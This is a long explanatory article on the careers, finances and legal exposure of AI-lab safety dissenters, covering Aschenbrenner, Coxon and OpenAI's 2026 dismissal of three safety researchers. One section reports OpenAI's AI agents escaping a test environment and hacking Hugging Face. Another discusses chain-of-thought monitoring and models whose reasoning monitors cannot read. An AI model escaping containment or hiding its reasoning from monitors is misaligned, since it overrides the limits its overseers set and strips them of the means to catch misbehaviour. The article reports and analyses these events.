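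Hilton stayed in non-profit research. In late 2025, *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from the safety-research training programme MATS, described him as executive director of the Alignment Research Center, which tries to explain mathematically how neural networks work. Paul Christiano has since returned to lead the centre, and Hilton remains as vice president of research. The centre lists him among its five full-time researchers.

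Wainwright left OpenAI in the same month as the letter and said that his faith in its non-profit structure had "significantly waned". He had co-written an influential paper on training language models with human feedback and co-founded the forecasting site Metaculus. According to his LinkedIn profile, he began another technical job in August 2024, so he was out of work for two or three months at most. Few engineers without a similar record could expect to find a job so quickly.

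Kumar's situation is the least clear. He leads Verifereum, an open-source project that uses mathematical proof to check programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The project held its first community event in February 2025. Public information doesn't show whether he wanted to leave AI or struggled to find a job in it.

### What Saunders asked the Senate for

Saunders resigned in February 2024 after three years at OpenAI, where he worked on the superalignment team. He announced his departure on LessWrong and answered "no comment" when another user asked why he had quit. On 17 September, he testified before a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe.

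He made two requests on behalf of insiders, according to El Touny. He asked for a list of government contacts who understood the technical issues and had the power to act on them, and he asked that lawmakers identify the legal protection insiders need when a company endangers the public without breaking a law.

The list of contacts would cost little to provide and would solve a problem that money does not. An engineer who discovers that thieves could easily copy a model may not know which agency handles such reports. If they choose an official who doesn't understand the issue, they take the risk of speaking and nothing happens. Going to a journalist is easier but brings more publicity and usually less legal protection.

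The request for legal protection concerns the same gap that Bullock and Arnold found in California's statute. In their hypothetical, a lab releases a model that its own tests show could plan devastating cyberattacks, then fires an employee who confidentially reports this to a government agency. They pointed out that federal employees are already protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger.

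Saunders spent little or no time outside the industry. METR's entry *William Saunders* still listed him as a member of its technical staff in April 2025. By June 2026, the entry said that he had left. AIWI reports that he now works at Anthropic, one of the largest labs, although he had criticised AI companies before the Senate, given interviews and supported new regulation.

### Hiring by a rival lab

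Jan Leike made the same move faster, joining Anthropic in May 2024, the same month he resigned from OpenAI. He had jointly led the superalignment team, and on resigning he wrote on X that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, he added, although OpenAI had publicly promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time of the promise.

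Together with Saunders and Ziegler, that makes three public critics of OpenAI's conduct who later worked for one of its main competitors. Hill.com estimated that nearly all of Anthropic's staff were millionaires on paper at its listing, which probably includes Saunders and Ziegler if they were still there. But Saunders seems to have joined no earlier than 2025, so a large part of his equity would not yet have vested.

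Anthropic had good reasons to hire these people that had nothing to do with rewarding dissent. They were experienced safety researchers, and Leike was one of the best known in the field. Their public criticism evidently did not put Anthropic off, but it was aimed mainly at a competitor. A lab would have less reason to hire someone who criticised the whole industry's race to build more powerful systems and had no rare technical skill. Someone who criticised Anthropic would have to look for a similar job at another lab.

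A former critic who takes such a job signs a new confidentiality agreement and acquires unvested equity in another lab, so criticising that lab later would put both the job and the equity at risk. Saunders could speak freely about the industry in September 2024 partly because he had little left to lose from it.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner also worked on the superalignment team, until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He gave his account on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June. He said that after a security incident at the company, he sent board members a memo calling its protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". He was particularly worried about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of secret training methods. He said the personnel department then gave him a warning for going to the board. According to Aschenbrenner,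 OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information, referring to a document on preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said that he had removed the sensitive parts and that colleagues often shared such documents.

OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the security concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Both accounts are consistent with his having sent a document outside the company. They differ on whether OpenAI would have fired him for it if he had never written to the board, which is very hard for an outsider to determine.

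Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, wrote about Aschenbrenner's firing again in his newsletter, thezvi, in October 2026. He found it credible that the company had used a pretext. He also noted that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly which action got him fired. That makes his account easier to check than if OpenAI had given only a vague reason, although he is still the main public source for what it told him.

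Under the American rules for nuclear workers that El Touny describes, an employee who disputes a dismissal has to show only that reporting a danger was a factor in it. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that employees who report certain kinds of financial misconduct also do not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. If similar rules had covered Aschenbrenner, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have dismissed him just for sharing the document.

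The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI lab staff who report security weaknesses that could let foreign countries steal model weights or secret methods. It covers reports made inside the company as well as to officials. Staff had no such federal protection in April 2024. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board is close to the case this provision describes, though Bullock and Arnold did not mention him when they explained it.

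### The essays and the fund

In the same week as the open letter, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series on the next decade of AI. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that companies would spend vast sums on chips, data centres and electricity to reach it, and that the US government would eventually take control of the effort. He repeated his warning that labs were failing to protect their secrets, but most of the series was a forecast.

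He then founded an investment fund with the same name. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By August 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal.

The $1.5 billion in Aschenbrenner's fund is more than 300 times the $4.49 million that donors gave Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. But the fund's money belongs to investors, who expect it back with a profit, while Aschenbrenner's own income comes from fees and his own investments. The fund's terms are not public, but a yearly fee of 2%, which is common for hedge funds, would bring in $30 million a year. Even after staff and office costs, that could leave far more than he is likely to have lost by leaving OpenAI.

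The investors were paying for his judgement about which companies would gain from AI. His time at OpenAI made that judgement credible, and his dismissal probably brought the essays more readers, but his complaint about security was not itself worth money to the investors. If AI companies keep expanding, the fund should do well whether or not they fix the problems he raised.

Kokotajlo, too, attracted donors with a forecast, so the two largest sums to reach dissenters from 2024 went to people who could describe the future persuasively and in detail. An engineer whose concern is that a lab cut a round of testing from two months to one week has nothing comparable to offer. That concern may be more useful to the public than a forecast, but once it is published, little is left for a donor or investor to fund.

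When he wrote to the board, Aschenbrenner could not have counted on later raising a large fund, and few people who lose a lab job could raise one.

### Careers that are missing from the record

Five of the letter's thirteen signatories have a publicly known employer, and all five appear to have good jobs. Six signed anonymously, Wainwright's employer is undisclosed and Kumar's is unknown. The share of signatories who found or kept good work could therefore be anywhere from 38% (5 of 13) to 100%. The five known cases don't narrow that range, because the other eight signatories may have fared differently.

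The four anonymous OpenAI employees are the most important missing cases because, like most potential dissenters, they had a salary, unvested shares and a manager who might find out. They may have stayed and done well, left quietly, or lost their jobs after OpenAI identified them.

AIWI cites an estimate that over 500 people may have signed OpenAI's old exit agreements, and only five have publicly said that OpenAI released them from the terms. Many of the others presumably did not want to criticise the company. But some may have wanted to speak out in 2022 or 2023, decided they could not afford to, and since moved on, and the cost of dissent was highest for them.

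Journalists also seldom hear of dissenters who found no backer, so press coverage can greatly overstate how often dissenters get support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people speak out and 20 of them find a backer. Journalists profile 15 of those 20 and only 4 of the other 80. Readers then see 19 profiles, of which 15, or 79%, end with support, although the true rate is 20%. If a backer is worth $2 million, as in the earlier worked example, a reader who trusts the profiles will overestimate a dissenter's expected support by almost $1.2 million.

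Some accounts are bleaker. El Touny wrote that everyone in the stories she collected had lost their job by dismissal or resignation, that they became "industry pariahs" and that some could not find work immediately afterwards. She did not identify the people who struggled or give a source for the claim. Nanda, whom she lists among other people who spoke out, never lost his job. Her profile of Aschenbrenner describes his dismissal and later advocacy but does not mention his fund. El Touny wants better laws and so has reason to choose the harshest cases, just as AIWI, which encourages insiders to seek its advice, has reason to show that people who spoke out went on to good careers.

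El Touny includes two people from outside the safety debate whose criticism concerned copyright. Louis Hunt resigned as finance chief of Liquid AI, a smaller AI company, and published examples of AI systems reproducing copyrighted texts word for word. El Touny does not say what work he found next. Suchir Balaji resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in August 2024 and said that its use of copyrighted material broke US law. He died by suicide that November, before he could testify in lawsuits against the company. She offers no evidence that his criticism, or anything OpenAI did in response, led to his death. His case does not count as a recovery, and neither man had received the grants or the fund that safety forecasters did.

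Even a complete list of jobs would miss some kinds of retaliation. A company that decides not to interview a former critic rarely tells them why, so AIWI could not have learned of it from the critic or the company. The list would also leave out the OpenAI stock that Saunders and Wainwright would have earned had they stayed.

There is no public count of how many of the six anonymous signatories still work at OpenAI, how many left by choice and how many believe they suffered for signing. Lessig, as the group's lawyer, may know who they are. He or AIWI could ask them and publish only the totals.

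## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026

Jacob Coxon was less senior than several people who had given similar warnings, but he reached a far larger audience. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and his posts about it had more than 100 million views by the next day. He has not announced a grant, a new employer or legal help since, so his case is a fairly good test of what publicity alone can do for a dissenter.

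Coxon, a Briton who studied mathematics at Cambridge, was 27 when he resigned. He worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety work, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with The Wall Street Journal.

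### The post and its audience

Coxon announced his resignation on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was referring to AI that far exceeds human ability and builds its own, more capable successors. He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives toned this down for the press.

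In the rest of the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carried in Turkish, he compared his two employers. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the scale of the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it well but carried on because they expected nobody else to behave responsibly. He asked researchers at the labs to use the moment to demand different conditions.

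The view count rose quickly, from 115 million on the evening of 9 September (Axios) to 125 million (Mint) and then more than 150 million on 10 September (Fortune 2026). An Associated Press report in Fortune described the first 100 million as people, but one user may account for several views, and many users probably scrolled past. Even so, the total far exceeded the roughly one million visitors that Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*, the most widely read work by any of the 2024 critics of OpenAI's safety record, had drawn to its website.

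### What he gave up and what he kept

Coxon discussed his finances in an interview with Axios the day after he resigned. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff had to stay for six before any of their stock vested, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He was responding to the common suspicion that lab staff exaggerate the power of AI because they own shares in the labs.

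Nobody has published the size of Coxon's Anthropic equity grant, so the dollar value of what he gave up can't be reliably estimated. Hill.com estimated that nearly all of Anthropic's employees held more than $1 million in equity at the November listing, but that figure covers people who stayed and does not separate those hired in the spring from those hired years earlier.

Press coverage emphasised that Coxon resigned two months before his first stock was due to vest. If his grant vested evenly over four years, he would have owned an eighth of it after six months and would have had to stay until 2030 to earn the rest. He would have reached the six-month mark in early November, about two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and he probably could not have sold his shares at once. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027, according to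 WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

Coxon kept his OpenAI equity. He said he had spent three years at the two labs, which leaves about two years and eight months at OpenAI. On a four-year schedule, about two thirds of his first grant would have vested by the time he left. He lost the rest by changing jobs, and Anthropic may have set its offer partly to make up for it, as companies often do when they hire from a rival. Investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, more than fifteen times its value when Kokotajlo resigned, though each share will have risen by less because the company has issued new ones.

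Mills noted that other researchers who had resigned over safety did so after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". A day later, NDTV reported as fact that most of them had cashed out first. Kokotajlo is an exception, because he believed he was forfeiting his vested shares. Coxon kept his vested shares but gave up his unvested ones.

### Criticising an industry and accusing an employer

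Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He told The Wall Street Journal that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon did not call the safety work at either lab fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure the labs were under.

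Coxon probably was not a whistleblower in the legal sense, though the Axios headline called him one, because he did not disclose a broken law or a particular hazard that an official could inspect.

Criticism this general is less risky in some ways than a specific accusation. Coxon acknowledged, according to Gizmodo, that he was not revealing secrets about what AI leaders believe, so Anthropic would have had little basis for claiming that he had broken a nondisclosure agreement. The company also could not easily dismiss him as a crank, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a 2023 statement, along with Altman, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If Coxon had claimed that a named team had skipped a safety test, he would have needed internal evidence to prove it, and Anthropic could have disputed both the claim and his right to share the evidence.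 Aschenbrenner had that kind of dispute with OpenAI, which said it had fired him for leaking.

But general criticism also has less legal protection. Although this mattered little to Coxon, who had already resigned, it matters to employees who want to stay, because the complaints most likely to be legally protected are also the most likely to anger their employer.

Coxon's largest known loss was his unvested Anthropic shares, which he would have lost by resigning even if he had left quietly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), said something at least as alarming the same week and did not resign.

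### Agreement from colleagues, doubts from critics

Hubinger replied publicly on X, "Jacob is correct here," adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. In a further comment quoted by NDTV, he said the risk from present models was low but he was worried about what self-improvement might produce. A second current employee also publicly agreed with Coxon, so Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) counted three Anthropic researchers who had spoken out in one night.

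Hubinger's agreement is good evidence that a senior researcher at Anthropic could say such things openly, but weaker evidence that junior staff could. He defended the company's intentions in the same reply, and he ran the work he said was falling short. An engineer who posted the same odds without defending the company's intentions might have faced more difficulty.

Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation. Mint, citing the Associated Press, noted the company's recent statement that it was working to put safety ahead of speed where they conflict. That statement is consistent with what Coxon wrote, and Anthropic has less reason to attack an employee for describing the risk in terms similar to its own. A lab whose leaders thought the danger imaginary might have reacted differently.

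Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont also responded, which brought Coxon more attention. However, a single senator's support does not give a dissenter legal protection.

One of the doubters, the computer scientist and author Newport, wrote about the episode in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He remembered hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months from runaway self-improvement, a prediction that failed. Coxon told the Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If that doesn't happen, critics will be able to cite another missed deadline, and Coxon's standing will suffer.

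In the thread, Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. He told TIME that, at minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up self-improvement, though he had no way to make them agree. Fortune's AI reporter was therefore only partly fair in complaining that Coxon left the public anxious and did not say what to do.

Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, attacked Coxon's motives in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argued that Coxon had feared AI for years before joining the labs, and had timed his exit for maximum effect with help from effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with its money and funds much AI safety work. As evidence, Goertzel cited Coxon's 2021 fellowship at a London college for political technology and a 2022 scholarship of $20,159 from Good Ventures, the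 foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The amount comes from another organisation's reading of the foundation's filings, and Goertzel conceded that the records of individual recipients no longer seemed to be public.

If true, the allegation would bear on whether donors had lowered the cost of Coxon's dissent. But $20,159 is about five weeks' pay at $200,000 a year, the starting salary for many OpenAI roles, and he would have received it four years before he resigned. The money might help explain his opinions, but it could not have replaced what he lost.

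Goertzel also wrote, half-jokingly, that he would probably hire Coxon for pre-training work if Coxon weren't a "doomer". Employers rarely say such things in public, so nobody can measure how often a critic's reputation keeps them from being hired.

### The OpenAI shares

On 9 November Coxon spoke at Stanford University with the political scientist Rob Reich, who asked him whether keeping his OpenAI stock undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" and, explaining why he had kept it, said, "I like money, bro." He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. He has not disclosed how much he holds, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

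People on social media mocked Coxon, and a few days later he reversed himself, promising to give everything he makes from the shares to AI safety organisations. He had still not named the recipients on 19 November, when The Standard published an AFP interview with him, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

Coxon's pledge may well cost him more than his loss in September of a grant of unknown size that he had barely begun to earn. By mid-November he had also promised to give away equity that had been vesting for more than two years in OpenAI, a company worth over a trillion dollars. The pledge resulted from public attention rather than an employer's demand, since few people would ask an unknown engineer to justify his investments. How much he will actually give up, and when, remains open because a promise to a newspaper audience is hard to enforce and OpenAI was still a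 private company.

Reich still had a point about credibility. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain, which was true of Anthropic's valuation, but he stood to gain from a rise in OpenAI's. Until he made the pledge, anyone who thinks warnings of superhuman AI help sell AI shares could have used that argument against him.

### His work since September

Coxon has dissented mostly by speaking publicly. He has spoken to Axios, the Journal, TIME and Wired, and on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he addressed protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. He told AFP that Anthropic should refuse to pursue self-improvement, and accused it of planning to start as early as 2027.

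No offer of money, work or legal help to him is on record, though he may have received some privately. He told AFP that he planned to work for a non-profit, but the two versions of that interview differ on what he might do there. The English version mentions AI safety research, while the French one, Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), mentions "recherche en prospective", the study of possible futures. The French fits better with the rest of what he said, because he added that he would like to do safety research but thought there was not enough time for it.

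Coxon told TIME in September that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project had inspired him and that he hoped to do work "in that vein", telling people what the world will look like. His statement is the clearest link between an earlier dissenter's success and a later dissenter's plans. Donors had given the organisation $4.49 million, so Coxon had reason to think someone might pay for such work. He has not said that the prospect of funding affected his decision to leave, and he did not claim to have a position waiting.

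At Stanford, Coxon said he had not been convinced that he was having more impact outside Anthropic than he would have had by staying and doing safety research, and that returning to a lab was "not completely out of the question". A return would give him a salary and a new grant of shares. Trying to return would also show whether a lab would hire someone who had called its industry a gamble with human lives.

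### How far the audience helped

Publicity probably gave Coxon some protection, though nobody has tested it. Anthropic had little to punish him for and no vested shares of his to withhold. But he criticised OpenAI just as harshly, and it still has influence over when he can sell his shares. If OpenAI shut him out of a share sale, as it once threatened to do to another former employee, it would now be front-page news, and OpenAI would know that. Current OpenAI staff could not rely on the same protection, and *AI #192*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, soon covered the company's dismissal of three safety researchers.

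Coxon gained almost no bargaining power. Someone who can credibly threaten to tell 100 million people about a problem might extract a concession before leaving, but Coxon did not know he could reach that many. He told AFP he had been "very surprised by everything", and he had already resigned by the time he had the audience. He argued at Stanford that the labs say they support slowing down only to keep their employees from leaving en masse. If he is right, a large group of staff who might all leave has leverage, but one pre-training researcher with four months' service has very little.

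His influence is harder to judge. He prompted Hubinger to say on the record that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which many readers would not otherwise have learned. But in November he was still asking Anthropic for the same basic commitment he had wanted in September. The attention also wore on him. AFP's reporter found him drawn and sometimes staring into space, although he said that he felt fine and that the state of the world scared him more than the turbulence in his own life.

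An employee deciding today whether to speak out could not count on an audience like his. Fortune noted that more senior and better-credentialed people had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023, and attributed the difference to reach and an unusually receptive political moment. That is one success in five among the warnings a journalist remembered, and the rate would be much lower if forgotten ones were counted. Coxon's message also suited a mass audience better than most complaints about AI labs, because "This could kill us all" needs no explanation, while a report that a lab shortened a test of its model's hacking skills needs several paragraphs. The engineer who makes that report is also likely to have less money to fall back on than Coxon, who had OpenAI shares, and to need a lawyer more.

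## The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026, about three weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. Coxon went public after resigning, but these three had voiced their worries about AI under their own names while working at OpenAI. They were respected in AI safety and had close contacts at outside safety organisations, so their case is a better guide than his to whether standing protects people who want to keep their jobs. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and that their criticism played no part. The three dispute this.

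### Their work and their warnings

Korbak and Balesni were known for work on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many recent models produce before they answer. Staff can read it for signs that a model is cheating or hiding something. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, the two led a paper arguing that AI companies should keep this reasoning open to monitoring. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times.

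Balesni mainly feared that companies would make models "much better at thinking inside their heads". Such a model might be more capable, but staff would have less of its reasoning to read when it misbehaved. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

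By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said that he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he had removed company secrets from the version he shared.

Wang was a program manager on the safety team, although most reports describe all three as researchers. Her main concern was the speed of AI progress, and she signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,386 lab employees asked the US government to help develop ways to slow it. She had also coined the term "pacing", according to the letter the three later wrote.

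All three also posted on X. Balesni wrote that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, about the same odds Hubinger gave at Anthropic. Wang called the race towards self-improving AI dangerous. Korbak wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Mowshowitz, who collected these posts on thezvi, also quoted a commentator who said the three had defended OpenAI when they thought outsiders were being unfair.

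These posts give OpenAI's account some support, because the company had let its staff say such things in public. But it may later have stopped tolerating such statements, or it may have tolerated posts on X and objected to conversations with outside experts.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI asked METR, the non-profit that had employed Saunders and Ziegler, to investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

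OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access. Staff disagreed over how much the outsiders should see. OpenAI said Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep them away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. Korbak said he had communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak's job required him to talk to Greenblatt as an auditor, but Greenblatt was also a public critic of some of the model designs that OpenAI most wanted to keep secret. A security team that could not read their messages could have trouble telling an innocent conversation from a leak.

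### Phones and disappearing messages

On 1 September the technology site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak.

OpenAI's security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the security team suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the messages that the three had exchanged with him on Signal. On some of the phones, the investigators found that the owner had set those chats to delete messages automatically.

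About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day The Wall Street Journal first reported them.

The content of the deleted messages can't be used to prove a leak or to clear Korbak and Balesni. Korbak called the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, where many people use it without having anything to hide. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

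Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information and said he never shares any with reporters. METR has since hired him, which suggests it did not believe he was the leaker, or at least saw no proof.

### The two accounts

OpenAI and the three researchers agree on when the dismissals happened and that outside contacts came up in the investigation, but they disagree on most of the important points.

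| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The three's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were pretexts, and OpenAI punished them for safety work |
| Confidential information | They mishandled it | They never shared any with outsiders |
| Safety criticism | OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns | It was the likely cause |
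| Explanation given | The company generally keeps employment matters private | They received nothing in writing about what they had mishandled |
| Contact with METR | The misconduct went beyond it | Korbak's bosses gave it as their only reason for dismissing him |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave it as the reason for dismissing her |

OpenAI added to its public explanation over the following week without making it more specific. On 1 October it said that three people, whom it did not name, had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then told Fortune it had found a "pattern of misconduct". On 9 October its research leaders wrote, in a longer statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026),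 that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published, but they did not describe the breach.

Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had told the three what this further breach was. He acknowledged that an employer can have legal, ethical and practical reasons to keep such details private. Publishing evidence against former staff could expose a company to a defamation claim or reveal the secret it was protecting. But a company that dismissed people on a pretext would also have reason to say nothing specific, so OpenAI's silence is poor evidence either way.

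Korbak's and OpenAI's accounts of the part METR played in his dismissal are hard to reconcile. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR when it spoke to Fortune. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the mishandling "went beyond" the work with an outside evaluator, which implies that this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

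Balesni said his bosses had told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied doing so and invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers with any specific concern, though he expected it would not.

Wang's dispute concerns an email account rather than outside contacts. She wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work, and she said she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier, when she no longer needed it. She said that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately, and shared the contents with nobody.

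If OpenAI did not object to her having the access, it may have objected to how she used it, which OpenAI hasn't described. Her case is therefore weaker evidence than Korbak's or Balesni's about the risk of talking to outside safety groups. But OpenAI questioned all three in the same leak investigation and dismissed them at the same hour. That could be because one thorough search found unrelated violations by three people, or because OpenAI wanted to get rid of three critics and found a different reason for each.

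Balesni raised another explanation. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation, "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer. If so, OpenAI's leaders sincerely but wrongly believed the three had leaked. Both the leaders' denial that they punished anyone for raising concerns and the researchers' denial that they leaked anything would then be true.

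Colleagues would have almost as much to fear if the dismissals were an honest mistake as if they were a pretext, because either way an employee could lose their job after an authorised conversation.

### Legal protection

Representative Greg Casar wrote on X that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send the company a demand for transparency. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the report that identified the gap in California's whistleblower statute, was more cautious. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quoted him as saying that the law protects Californians who disclose information to the government or inside their own company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that covered disclosures to a safety non-profit, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He wanted more facts before deciding whether the dismissals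 were right.

Balesni did raise his concerns internally, with a board member and an executive. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, partly closed the gap Bullock had identified. It protects lab staff who work on safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, internally or to the authorities, even if the lab has broken no law. Balesni's warning about future model designs may not have been specific enough to qualify, and he would also have to show that the warning contributed to his dismissal. The three may have other claims, for example under their contracts, but these depend on unpublished terms.

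Bullock commented before the three had given their side. METR was examining the hack at OpenAI's request, so Korbak's conversations with it were at least partly authorised. If he stayed within that authorisation, he needed exact instructions from OpenAI on what he could tell METR rather than whistleblower protection.

### The October letter

The three sent a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees and published it on 8 October. They wrote that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied being the source for The Information's article. They also said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, which OpenAI could confirm or deny without revealing secrets.

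They made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its public promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon it.
2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
3. It should support open discussion between its own safety researchers and those elsewhere.

The first refers to Altman's pledge on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The letter also contained a request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

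The three did not ask for their jobs back, so OpenAI could agree with their recommendations without giving up much. On 7 October, the day before they published the letter, an OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Wang replied on X, "Let's see how that pans out."

Rules on outside contact would probably help colleagues more than the three recommendations. An engineer who knows that they may discuss a test result with METR, but not the model's design, can estimate the risk of a conversation. Anthropic set such a rule in October, when it gave METR staff "employee-like access" and told its employees to share information with METR, except for a few categories that included model architectures. OpenAI's leak investigation also centred on architectures, so OpenAI is not unusual in treating them as secret, but its staff might have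 avoided trouble with a rule as clear as Anthropic's.

### Evidence that colleagues are afraid

The most direct evidence of a chilling effect comes from the three researchers. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues said they were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid of raising safety concerns. Wang wrote on X that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". She also said that staff were hearing vague rumours intended to discredit her and the others.

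These reports are second-hand, from people who have a grievance and name no colleagues. They could still be true, because frightened employees are more likely to confide in friends who have just lost their jobs than in a journalist, and the researchers would be reckless to name those employees. But outsiders can't tell how many people Korbak heard from.

Mowshowitz wrote in October that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the three, while people at OpenAI had not commented at all. In July, by contrast, nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed the statement on pacing, according to the three's count in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*.

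Staff may have stayed silent out of fear, because they knew facts that supported the company, or because a lawyer had told them not to discuss a personnel matter. Signing a public statement with hundreds of others is also much safer than contradicting your employer about why it dismissed someone.

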